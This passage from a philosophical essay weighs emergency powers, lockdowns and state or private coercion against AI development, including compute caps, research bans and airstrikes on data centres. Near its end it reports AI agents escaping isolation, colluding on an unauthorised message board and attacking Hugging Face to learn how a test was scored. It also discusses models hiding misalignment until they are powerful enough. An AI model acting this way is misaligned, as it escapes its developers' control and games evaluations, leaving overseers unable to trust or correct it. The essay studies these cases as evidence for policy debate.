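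Slenzok (2021), in *Libertarianism, Property Rights, and the COVID-19 Pandemic Policies*, rejects all universal restrictions, from lockdowns to mask mandates, without relying on any theory of risk. He argues that whether an act is aggression depends on who owns what. A boxer who takes a punch has no complaint, because he agreed to the fight and the owner of the ring allowed it. Likewise, a pub owner may decide how much infection risk to allow in the pub, and customers who enter during a known pandemic accept that risk. On this view, a state that closes the pub violates the owner's rights.

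Streets and parks are harder for Slenzok, since they have no private owner to set the rules. He argues that nobody owns them, because the state paid for them with money it had taken by force, and taxpayers never acquired them by settling them, making them, receiving them from an earlier owner or accepting them as compensation. So nobody has the right to decide how much infection is acceptable there. People have only what legal theorists call a naked liberty to use such places, meaning that they do no wrong by being there but others have no duty to make room for them. The first person to arrive may stay, and anyone who joins them later accepts the risk of infection.

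Slenzok allows that someone who knows he is infected may be committing aggression if he approaches people without warning them. He also sets aside the question of quarantine for known carriers. He is right that people can consent to a risk, and that closing a private club whose members all want to meet needs more justification than stopping a stranger from coughing on them. But a member infected at the club may pass the disease to his family or a nurse, who never consented to the risk.

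The rule of first come, first served also gives strange results. If I am sitting alone in a park and you sit down beside me, only you have accepted the risk that the other person poses. Slenzok concedes that excessive contact with someone who was there first might breach that person's rights, and he relies on social conventions to settle what people have accepted. If conventions can settle that, a community could presumably adopt one that requires people to keep their distance during an epidemic.

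His argument also does not depend on how many people will die. If no owner has the authority to restrict a street, that is true whether a virus causes a bad cold or will kill a hundred million people. Slenzok welcomes this result because he holds that an act either violates property rights and should be forbidden, or doesn't and should be allowed. In a footnote, he observes that Huemer never argued that some greater good, such as the survival of the human race, justifies restrictions that violate rights. Slenzok therefore does not need to answer defenders of the catastrophe exception, who would make exactly that argument.

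Dominiak, Israel and Fegley (2025), in *Pandemic Policies, Public Domain, and Libertarianism*, share most of Slenzok's assumptions but disagree about who owns public streets. They imagine a state that taxes people in gold coins and uses the coins to build a highway. In their view, the taxpayers never stopped owning the gold, so they own the highway. By extension, taxpayers own most of what the state has built with their money, and officials should manage it as condominium residents manage their shared hallways and gardens.

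On this view, officials may require reasonable precautions in a courthouse or city hall, where people sometimes have to go, but not on a beach, where nobody has to go. They may not impose a lockdown, just as a landlord can insist that tenants wear clothes in the hallway but can't trap them in their flats by forbidding them to use it. The hallway analogy is a good argument for letting people reach a shop or a hospital, which most lockdowns allowed. It is a weaker argument for letting them go anywhere a private owner would admit them, since a condominium might close its hallway for a day to contain a gas leak.

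### Fear, and getting back to normal

In *Nozick, the pandemic and fear*, Elias Moser (2021) defends lockdowns on grounds closer to Nozick's own. Moser starts from Nozick's argument that the public may forbid acts that cause general fear, even when the person who does them would compensate the victims. Because people fear the worst outcome, they are willing to forbid conduct that might cause it and to give up their own liberty to engage in it. Moser concludes that without this fear, the state could treat a pandemic like air pollution and other ordinary risks.

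Peter Jones replied in the same journal issue. In their introduction to the issue, *What makes for successful deployment of fear during a crisis?*, Johnson, Flinders and Degerman report that he separates the emotion of fear from the recognition of a risk. The distinction is important because a calm population could still see that a virus was deadly, and it would be odd if their calm left the state with less power to protect them. A panicking population could also demand restrictions that the facts didn't support. Jones also thinks that Nozick might accept lockdowns, even though most of them were not meant to prevent violations of rights. He argues that it would be strange if respecting citizens' rights in a pandemic could only leave those citizens worse off.

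This is a sensible objection to a theory on which rights harm everybody. But lockdowns did not benefit everyone equally, and people who gain from a restriction can't waive the rights of those who lose by it. Jones's remark supports restrictions that leave everyone better off. It gives less support to restricting a student who is in little danger and loses a year of ordinary life to protect older people.

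Making fear the justification for restrictions also lets governments manufacture that justification, if they are allowed to encourage fear so that people obey. Johnson and colleagues argue that fear can be a rational response to a pandemic, and that governments should recognise its value in getting people to comply with emergency powers at the start of a crisis. They also warn that dictatorships usually rest on long emergencies. Recognition of risk is a better basis for restrictions, since outsiders can check whether the risk is real.

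Nozick would also require compensating the people whom a ban disadvantages. Wage subsidies provided some compensation, but money can't easily make up for everything that people lost. *Trading off lives and livelihoods* credits the restrictions with saving lives but lists isolation, domestic violence, mental illness, suicide and months of missed school among their costs. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith opposed lockdowns partly because of the political value of basic liberties and partly because of the roles that different stages play in a human life. For example, someone confined at home for the year after leaving school may not be able to have the experiences of that year later.

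Rainey and Giubilini, in *Return to Status Quo Ante*, defend strict lockdowns on condition that they end. They rank life and basic health above freedom of movement, because people need to be alive and reasonably well to enjoy any other freedom. In normal times a society balances these values against one another, but in an emergency, they argue, free movement would cause too many deaths, so the state may act more like a utilitarian and save as many people as possible. It must still choose the least restrictive policy that will work.

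Taken alone, this argument would also justify a lockdown for seasonal flu, which few people think is warranted, because life is always a precondition of other freedoms. Rainey and Giubilini limit the argument by drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions are legitimate when they come out of public discussion. A virus interrupts that discussion without contributing to it, so an emergency government may act to preserve the norms that people had already agreed on but has no authority to create new ones. Even a good reform, such as a universal basic income, has to wait until normal politics resumes.

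One proposal is that an emergency power committee, separate from the ordinary executive, should run the response while courts, the statistics office and other public bodies scrutinise it. Nobody would have a duty to obey the committee after the emergency. Separating it from the executive would help with the problem of the competent judge, because ministers would no longer control the powers they had declared necessary. But the committee would have its own interest in prolonging the emergency, so somebody else would have to decide when it was over.

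The demand that measures be reversible distinguishes a lockdown, which the state can lift, from the operation on the immune woman, which kills her. Even a lockdown is not fully reversible, since reopening schools doesn't give children back the lessons they missed. Being able to reverse a measure also doesn't show whether it was worth taking. Rainey and Giubilini point out that a successful lockdown may look unnecessary afterwards because it prevented the deaths, and that people would have no way to find out whether it really was.

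### How governments have used these powers

Comparisons between countries offer some evidence about whether emergency powers work as their defenders expect. In "Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers" (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They scored each constitution by how much additional power it gives the executive and compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters, controlling for disaster severity.

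They expected stronger powers to save lives, but more people died where the executive gained more power. They found it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. These are correlations, and a country with a weak administration might both write sweeping emergency powers and cope badly with earthquakes. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a stronger executive makes people safer.

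During the pandemic the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, tracked emergency measures in 144 countries and recorded seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, measures without a time limit, restrictions on the media and derogation from rights that no state may suspend. In its report on 2020, V-Dem found major violations in 9 democracies, moderate ones in 23, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. "Pandemic Backsliding" (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, analysed the data and found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths from the virus. V-Dem did not count a lockdown as a violation if it was lawful, proportionate and limited in time, so this finding doesn't show that lockdowns failed. It does suggest that governments didn't need censorship or open-ended powers to save lives.

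Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in "Autocratization by Decree" (2021). They found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Some of these declines may have had the same cause as the emergency, such as a civil conflict. Some leaders may also have declared an emergency because they already intended to weaken democracy.

These findings are good evidence about what happens when governments have a catastrophe exception. They give citizens reason to doubt a leader who asks for more power, and they give the people who write constitutions reason to make emergencies hard to declare and easy to end. They can't show whether infringing a right would be wrong if the catastrophe were real and nothing else would prevent it. Absolutists and threshold deontologists disagree about that case, and both could accept all of the findings.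 The data also come from floods, epidemics and conflicts that the countries survived, so they provide very little evidence about how a government would behave if humanity's survival were at stake.

In recent cases, the outcome has depended heavily on who could end the emergency. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming he had to protect the country from anti-state forces. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office after finding no crisis that called for military rule.

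El Salvador's emergency is a harder case because the government can point to results. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, the legislature suspended several rights, including an arrested person's right to a lawyer. By the spring of 2025, it had renewed the suspension every month for three years, and police had arrested about 85,000 people, more than one in 80 inhabitants. President Nayib Bukele acknowledged in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people.

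El Salvador officially recorded 1,147 murders in 2021 and 114 in 2024. Murders had been falling steeply since 2015, so the arrests can't explain the whole decline, but they very probably explain some of it. Most Salvadorans also supported the arrests. Someone could therefore argue that the measures were justified in 2022. Renewing them in 2025 is much harder to defend, because Article 4 requires a state to restore suspended rights once the danger has passed, and by the government's own figures it largely had.

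## State coercion to prevent an AI catastrophe

Governments usually claim emergency powers once people are dying or an attack has begun. Some researchers want states to act against artificial intelligence before anyone has built the systems they fear. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their case for coercion can be put as an argument with four premises.

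1. Advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Coercion by states would greatly reduce the risk.
3. Nothing milder would reduce it enough.
4. States may infringe people's rights to avert a danger of that size.
5. Therefore states may infringe people's rights to stop anyone from building such AI.

The fourth premise is the catastrophe exception, which is needed only if the coercion infringes a right. Plenty of coercion doesn't. Police, for example, can take a drunk driver's keys without showing that millions of lives depend on it. If restricting AI developers is similar, a government can justify it by a danger much smaller than extinction, and absolutists can agree.

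### What each proposal would do, and to whom

The mildest proposals would make developers obtain licences and let outside auditors inspect their work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. The right to life forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily and also requires it to protect them from threats, including threats that private companies create. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights tied this duty to a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, but later decisions are broader. The UN Human Rights Committee now refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and it has considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court has applied the duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes.

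Druzin and colleagues add the precautionary principle to these cases. It holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They conclude that states must license and supervise AI development. They also think it logical to make developers prove that a system is safe before selling it, though they concede that this version of the principle lacks enough international support.

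Engineers understand reservoirs far better than anyone understands superintelligence, so a court might not take the last step. Even if it did, a duty to protect people doesn't settle what a state may do to others to fulfil it. The German judges who struck down the law on hijacked aircraft accepted that the state had a duty to protect people on the ground, but held that it could use only constitutional means. So the right to life gives states a good reason to license AI developers, who have no right to expose millions of people to a danger that nobody has examined, but it doesn't give states a reason to bomb anyone.

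A cap on computing power is stricter, because it forbids some systems however careful their developers are. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and a government can limit that arithmetic. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023), who helped found the Californian non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling that falls as training methods improve. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024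 without international monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI's governance team, wrote the most detailed version, a full treaty with fifteen articles, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Whether a cap needs the catastrophe exception depends on how the harm would happen. Nozick protected acts that become dangerous only if somebody later decides to do wrong. If the fear is that terrorists will use a model to design a virus, training the model is arguably such an act. If the fear is that the model will escape its developers' control, no human being has to make a further wrong decision. Even if the model makes one, the developer is responsible for it, just as a man who keeps a tiger in his flat is responsible for what the tiger does. Such a developer resembles Nozick's driver with epilepsy, whom others may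 stop from driving without infringing his rights if they compensate him for any disadvantage.

Bans on research are harder to defend in this way. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), such as cheaper training methods and more efficient chips. States could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

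A mathematician who publishes a cheaper way to train models endangers nobody until someone else uses it, so Nozick's principle protects her. A ban on publishing therefore needs the catastrophe exception, unless its defenders can show that releasing a method is itself dangerous, like leaving a loaded gun in a playground. A ban would also limit her free expression as well as her income, because publishing and teaching are forms of expression. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret since 1946, even when private citizens work it out independently. The Supreme Court never decided whether the Constitution allows this, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb.

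Nick Bostrom considers mass surveillance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might be black, meaning that it destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would do it, and a government could prevent this only by watching everybody. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, whose cameras and microphones send pictures and sound to software that alerts officials to suspicious behaviour.

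Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now, and he warns that it could make tyranny permanent. He claims only that if such a technology exists, the world can't be safe without far more preventive policing and global government than it has. Such surveillance would cover billions of bystanders, so it needs the catastrophe exception if anything does. AI doesn't yet require surveillance of this kind, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and inspectors can monitor data centres instead of people. That would change if people could train dangerous models at home.

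### Force against another country's data centres

The most drastic proposals involve attacking other states. Yudkowsky wrote that if "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster" (a large group of AI chips), governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is necessary to make large training runs less likely.

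Scher and colleagues attach more conditions. Their treaty lets a state use force only as a last resort and on "credible evidence" that someone "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence, in breach of the treaty's limits. The action must be "necessary and proportionate". The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. But another article weakens the evidence requirement by stating that unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A country that trained a translation model above the limits without permission would therefore meet the evidence requirement, whatever it intended.

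In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mostly predict what states will do, and say less about what states are permitted to do. They expect a great power to respond to a rival nearing superintelligence by spying on the rival's project, then sabotaging it secretly, then attacking it openly with computer viruses. The last step might be to bomb the data centres, though they call this "likely unnecessary". They name the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger the cities.

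A prediction that states will attack doesn't justify the attack. In this theory, a state might attack a rival's project because it is going well, since a country that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else. Nozick denied that a country may start a war merely because its neighbour is growing stronger. The attacker would have to show that its rival's dominance would be a catastrophe for people, not just a loss of influence for its own government.

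Even a well-aimed strike would kill people who are not liable to attack, such as electricians and cleaners. The ordinary rules of war sometimes permit such deaths because they are a side effect, unlike the deaths in Walzer's case of bombing civilians on purpose. But those rules concern states already fighting or under attack, and a country that trains a model has not attacked anyone. A reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the strikes would fall on countries that had never signed the agreement. Those countries have broken no promise, so only the danger itself could justify attacking them.

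A nuclear war would kill far more bystanders. If a strike has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, it causes 10 million expected deaths. It would have to lower the risk of extinction by an eighth of a percentage point just to save as many of the people now alive. A threshold deontologist would require a much larger reduction, and the ratio of 1,000 to 1 in Wonnell's bomb case would rule out the strike. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky wants readers to fear hypothetical deaths from AI more than the nuclear war his policy would probably cause. Yudkowsky did not say that war was probable, and both dangers are hypothetical. But he gave no figures for either, and without them we cannot tell whether the strike would save lives.

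### Testing the premises

The philosophical argument that AI threatens humanity is weaker than its use in policy suggests. Vold and Harris set it out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). People could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and might then be unable to control it. Its goals might conflict with human values, because a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. And almost any goal gives a system reason to pursue certain others, such as improving itself, some of which are likely to harm human interests (a claim known as instrumental convergence). It follows only that people could build AI that threatens humanity. A state that wants to infringe rights needs to know how likely that is, and Vold and Harris describe speculation about how or when such events might occur as subjective and impossible to verify.

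Surveys of experts are a poor substitute for verification, but they show that the worry is not confined to a fringe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked about a future in which AI outperforms humans at every task, 38% gave at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That survey is now three years old, a long time in this field. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, or people who already worry may be the ones who read about them.

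Observations of actual systems are more informative. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

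The agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, so the incident is weak evidence that AI will want to kill people. It is much better evidence that a developer can lose control of its systems before selling them, even if nobody decides to misuse them. It also fits the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well, because the agents did something harmful to do better at an ordinary task.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report (October 2026) bears more directly on how large the danger is now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently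 ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

This is a reason not to take extreme measures today. A government that bombed a data centre in 2026 would be killing people to stop systems that an independent evaluator thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But that assessment depends on the models' limits, which developers are working to remove. If METR is right, nobody has shown that the risk will stay low when they succeed.

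It is less clear whether coercion would reduce the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a voluntary moratorium would fail, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues largely agree, and propose inspections, chip tracking and the threat of force. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Coercion could also make things worse by starting a war or driving research into secret military laboratories.

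The hardest claim to establish is that milder measures would not be enough, because governments have tried so few of them. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The threat of such lawsuits can't deter a company from causing a disaster that would leave no courts, but it may lead the company to take precautions against smaller accidents that also prevent larger ones.

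### Critics of coercion, and the replies

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and rebuild their work around them. They therefore expect societies to have time to notice problems and respond. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from many kinds of failure, such as stronger cyber defences and better reporting of accidents. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this would require sweeping restrictions and leave everyone else dependent on those few.

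Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption is good when the danger comes from hospitals or banks relying too much on AI. It is less reassuring about systems that cause harm inside the company that built them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, perhaps rightly, that ordinary security would have stopped those agents. Scher and colleagues object that defence may lag behind attack and, for some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may never catch up.

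In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance of extinction, so their numbers are guesses. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. This is a strong objection to surveillance and airstrikes. But a state that lets developers continue also relies on a belief that reasonable people reject, namely that the danger is small, and it exposes those people to the danger without asking for their consent.

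The disagreement about probability matters more for some state actions than for others. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 1% risk from AI would be more than three thousand times that limit, so someone who estimates 1% and someone who estimates 50% should both conclude that developers are imposing a serious risk on everyone. They may still disagree about airstrikes on data centres, which would harm bystanders needlessly if the estimate behind them was mistaken. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article estimated the risk at about 1% and said that at such odds most people would find the proposals deranged. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety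 research. Both could be right, because a 1% risk could justify decades of research without justifying airstrikes.

Critics also object that people will die if AI is delayed. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain and its dangers speculative, and would delay regulation until regulators know more. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article calculated that if only very advanced AI can stop people from dying of old age, a thirty-year ban would cause between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths.

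The table gives the length of delay at which the lives lost would equal the lives saved among people now alive. This length depends on how many of the roughly 60 million deaths each year AI would prevent. The delay starts when AI would otherwise have begun to save people.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Delay that cancels this if AI would prevent every death | Delay that cancels this if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
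|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 800 million | 13 years | 133 years |
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 16 months | 13 years |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | 7 weeks | 16 months |

A long ban that barely reduces the risk would do people now alive far more harm than good if AI would otherwise cure nearly everything. But even a tenth of deaths is an optimistic figure, and a ban need not stop all medical progress. Scher and colleagues would let people keep building specialised AI for diagnosis and drug discovery.

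Anyone who relies on these figures and also believes in constraints faces another difficulty. A developer who hurries for the sake of the sick exposes billions of healthy people to a risk of death without asking them. If he justifies this by the number of patients he will save, he is appealing to a version of the catastrophe exception himself. The patients have a strong claim to help, but it isn't obvious that this claim extends to help that puts everyone else's life at risk.

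A more practical objection is that coercion could concentrate too much power in the state, and the record of emergency powers gives this some support. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is coming would be accepting a certain increase in state power to prevent a concentration of private power that might never happen.

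The hardest reply for critics to answer is that waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. Yudkowsky points out that people usually learn to make a technology safe by making mistakes, and nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone. Scher and colleagues add that states have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control every copy of it, which would require much more intrusive measures. There may also be no clear warning. Sterri and Skjelbred observe in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a system might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

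Sterri and Skjelbred respond to philosophers who suggested letting AI accidents happen so that the public would support a ban. They doubt that anyone may allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They then propose letting rapid automation put people out of work so that labour movements will demand the ban, and admit that this is ethically dubious too. Their proposal is worse than dubious if it includes opposing measures that would help the unemployed, as they suggest it might. The workers would be bystanders, and the benefit to everyone else would depend on a long chain of political guesses being right.

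On its own, the argument about waiting would also justify almost any restriction, because anyone can describe a disaster that would leave no time for proof. It is persuasive here because there is some evidence of a real danger, including a developer that lost control of hundreds of agents. That evidence is enough to justify precautions against developers, but measures that harm bystanders should require evidence about the particular project they would stop.

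### Working through a cap on computing power

A cap is the easiest proposal to examine in detail, because Scher and colleagues give numbers. They would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

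Most of the people the cap would stop are not trying to build a superintelligence. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they would limit the amount of computation used in training instead. Many developers would therefore be like healthy people under lockdown, and whether the cap infringes their rights again depends on whether the evidence or the facts determine who counts as a threat. Even if it does, the freedom they lose is much less important than the freedom to leave the house.

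The disaster is clearly large enough, even if only the eight billion people now alive count. Whether it is probable enough depends on how much the cap would reduce the risk. If, for illustration, the cap lowered the risk from 10% to 6%, it would save 320 million lives in expectation. If it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.6%, it would save 32 million. Both figures are far above a threshold of a million, but they depend on guesses, which are a poor reason for infringing anyone's rights. Guesses give better support to a safety rule that infringes no rights, since states often regulate dangers that nobody can measure precisely.

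The cap is most open to challenge on whether it is necessary, since governments could first try licences and audits, which are less restrictive. Scher and colleagues themselves describe a gradual approach in which the United States and China begin by exchanging information and notifying each other of large training runs. METR's review suggests that audits can expose a weak safety case but might miss a real danger. That supports preparing a cap now and imposing it if developers can't show that more capable models are safe. Waiting would make the cap harder to enforce, however, because every year adds more chips for inspectors to find.

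The cap would also lose its effect unless states did more than limit arithmetic. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After t years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take

10^24 ÷ 3^t.

This reaches 10^22 after a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much arithmetic in about a week, and nobody would be monitoring them. Scher and colleagues therefore need their ban on research to keep the cap effective. That ban restricts people who endanger nobody directly, so a government can't defend the whole package on the grounds that the cap alone infringes no rights.

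A cap on training new models would not stop people from using existing ones to find better methods. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would work if states adopted it in late 2025, partly because the models of that time didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Leading laboratories now rely on models for a growing share of their research, so inspectors would also have to watch what people do with existing models.

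The treaty is weakest on who decides. Its executive council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. The council would review any use of force afterwards, but if one of the two had launched the attack, it could presumably block a finding against itself. Walzer's emergency cabinet has the same fault on a smaller scale. In the treaty's case, the countries with the most to gain from the rules would judge their own use of them. A legislature that capped training within its own borders would have a much better claim to authority, because it answers to the developers it restricts and to the people it protects, but it would achieve less because developers elsewhere could continue.

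Most of those affected could be compensated. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. If the American government did seize chips, Scher and colleagues note, it could use its power to take private property for public use, which requires payment. On Nozick's account, a company would have no claim to the profits of an activity that endangers everyone. Researchers who lost their careers would have a better claim. A programme founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills, and states could do the same for AI researchers. Nobody could compensate patients who would have lived if AI had advanced faster, which is a reason to make the exceptions for medical research generous.

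The treaty has no end date. It would last until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, among other conditions, and either government could veto a change. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. An indefinite cap is acceptable if it is an ordinary safety rule, like the ban on drunk driving. But the ban on publishing and the monitoring of researchers infringe rights, so only an emergency can justify them. They should lapse after a few years unless legislatures vote to renew them based on new evidence.

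## Private force and law-breaking against AI development

Proposals to cap computing power or bomb data centres leave the decision to governments. But if a danger to everyone can justify a state in infringing people's rights, perhaps it can also justify a private person in doing so.

Nothing in the catastrophe exception limits it to states. The doctors in the virus case hold no public office, and the hiker who broke into the cabin was saving only himself. Walzer denied individuals the exemption for supreme emergencies, but he was considering someone who kills a bystander to save her own life, not someone who hopes to save everyone. A threshold deontologist therefore can't reject private action against AI companies just because it is private. She has to consider what the person does, whom it harms and what it is likely to achieve.

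### From rallies to violence

Lawful protest infringes nobody's rights. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that activists rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to call for a freeze on rapid AI development. A hunger strike is more drastic but harms only the striker. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, one activist ended his hunger strike after 30 days without a response from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because his body was starting to shut down.

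Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking that aims to change a law or policy. It usually infringes an owner's right to control a building and other people's freedom to come and go. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes 13 students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026.

Sabotage destroys or disables property, and it rarely affects only the owner. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an online essay, points out that hospitals, emergency services and utilities depend on the same data centres and cloud providers as AI companies. Someone who means to damage only a company's machines could kill a hospital patient. Violence against people infringes the rights with the highest thresholds.

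On a sliding scale, a blockade might be permissible to prevent a harm much smaller than human extinction. The law permits less, as the case of Wynd Kaufmyn shows. She belonged to Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience, and prosecutors said she helped chain shut the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters in 2025. Gazetteer SF reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defence that Israel's Supreme Court had left open to interrogators. The lawyer had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the court quashed the subpoena.

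In June 2026 a jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". In August Kaufmyn reported to jail to serve 14 days (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026).

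Necessity was a difficult defence because a defendant in California has to show that she had no adequate legal alternative, and closing one entrance for a while would not have saved anyone from extinction. The moral case for civil disobedience is better than the legal one because it doesn't depend on the blockade averting the disaster. A blockade draws attention to an argument and leaves the decision to the public. Protesters who wait for the police also submit their conduct to a court, much as Henry Shue wanted officials to do if they tortured in an emergency. That doesn't excuse every method. Chaining a door shut is harder to justify than sitting in front of it, because a chained door can trap people in a fire.

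### Threats and an attack

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff there (Fortune, *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, 2026). Stop AI announced that one of its leaders had disappeared and might be a danger to himself or others. The group said it knew of no specific threat but had warned the major AI companies. A forum post, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, reproduces Stop AI's statement and another in which PauseAI US, a separate group, condemned violence and threats of violence.

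On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The complaint, summarised in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him with a document that opposed AI and called for the killing of AI executives and investors. State prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, though nobody was hurt, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

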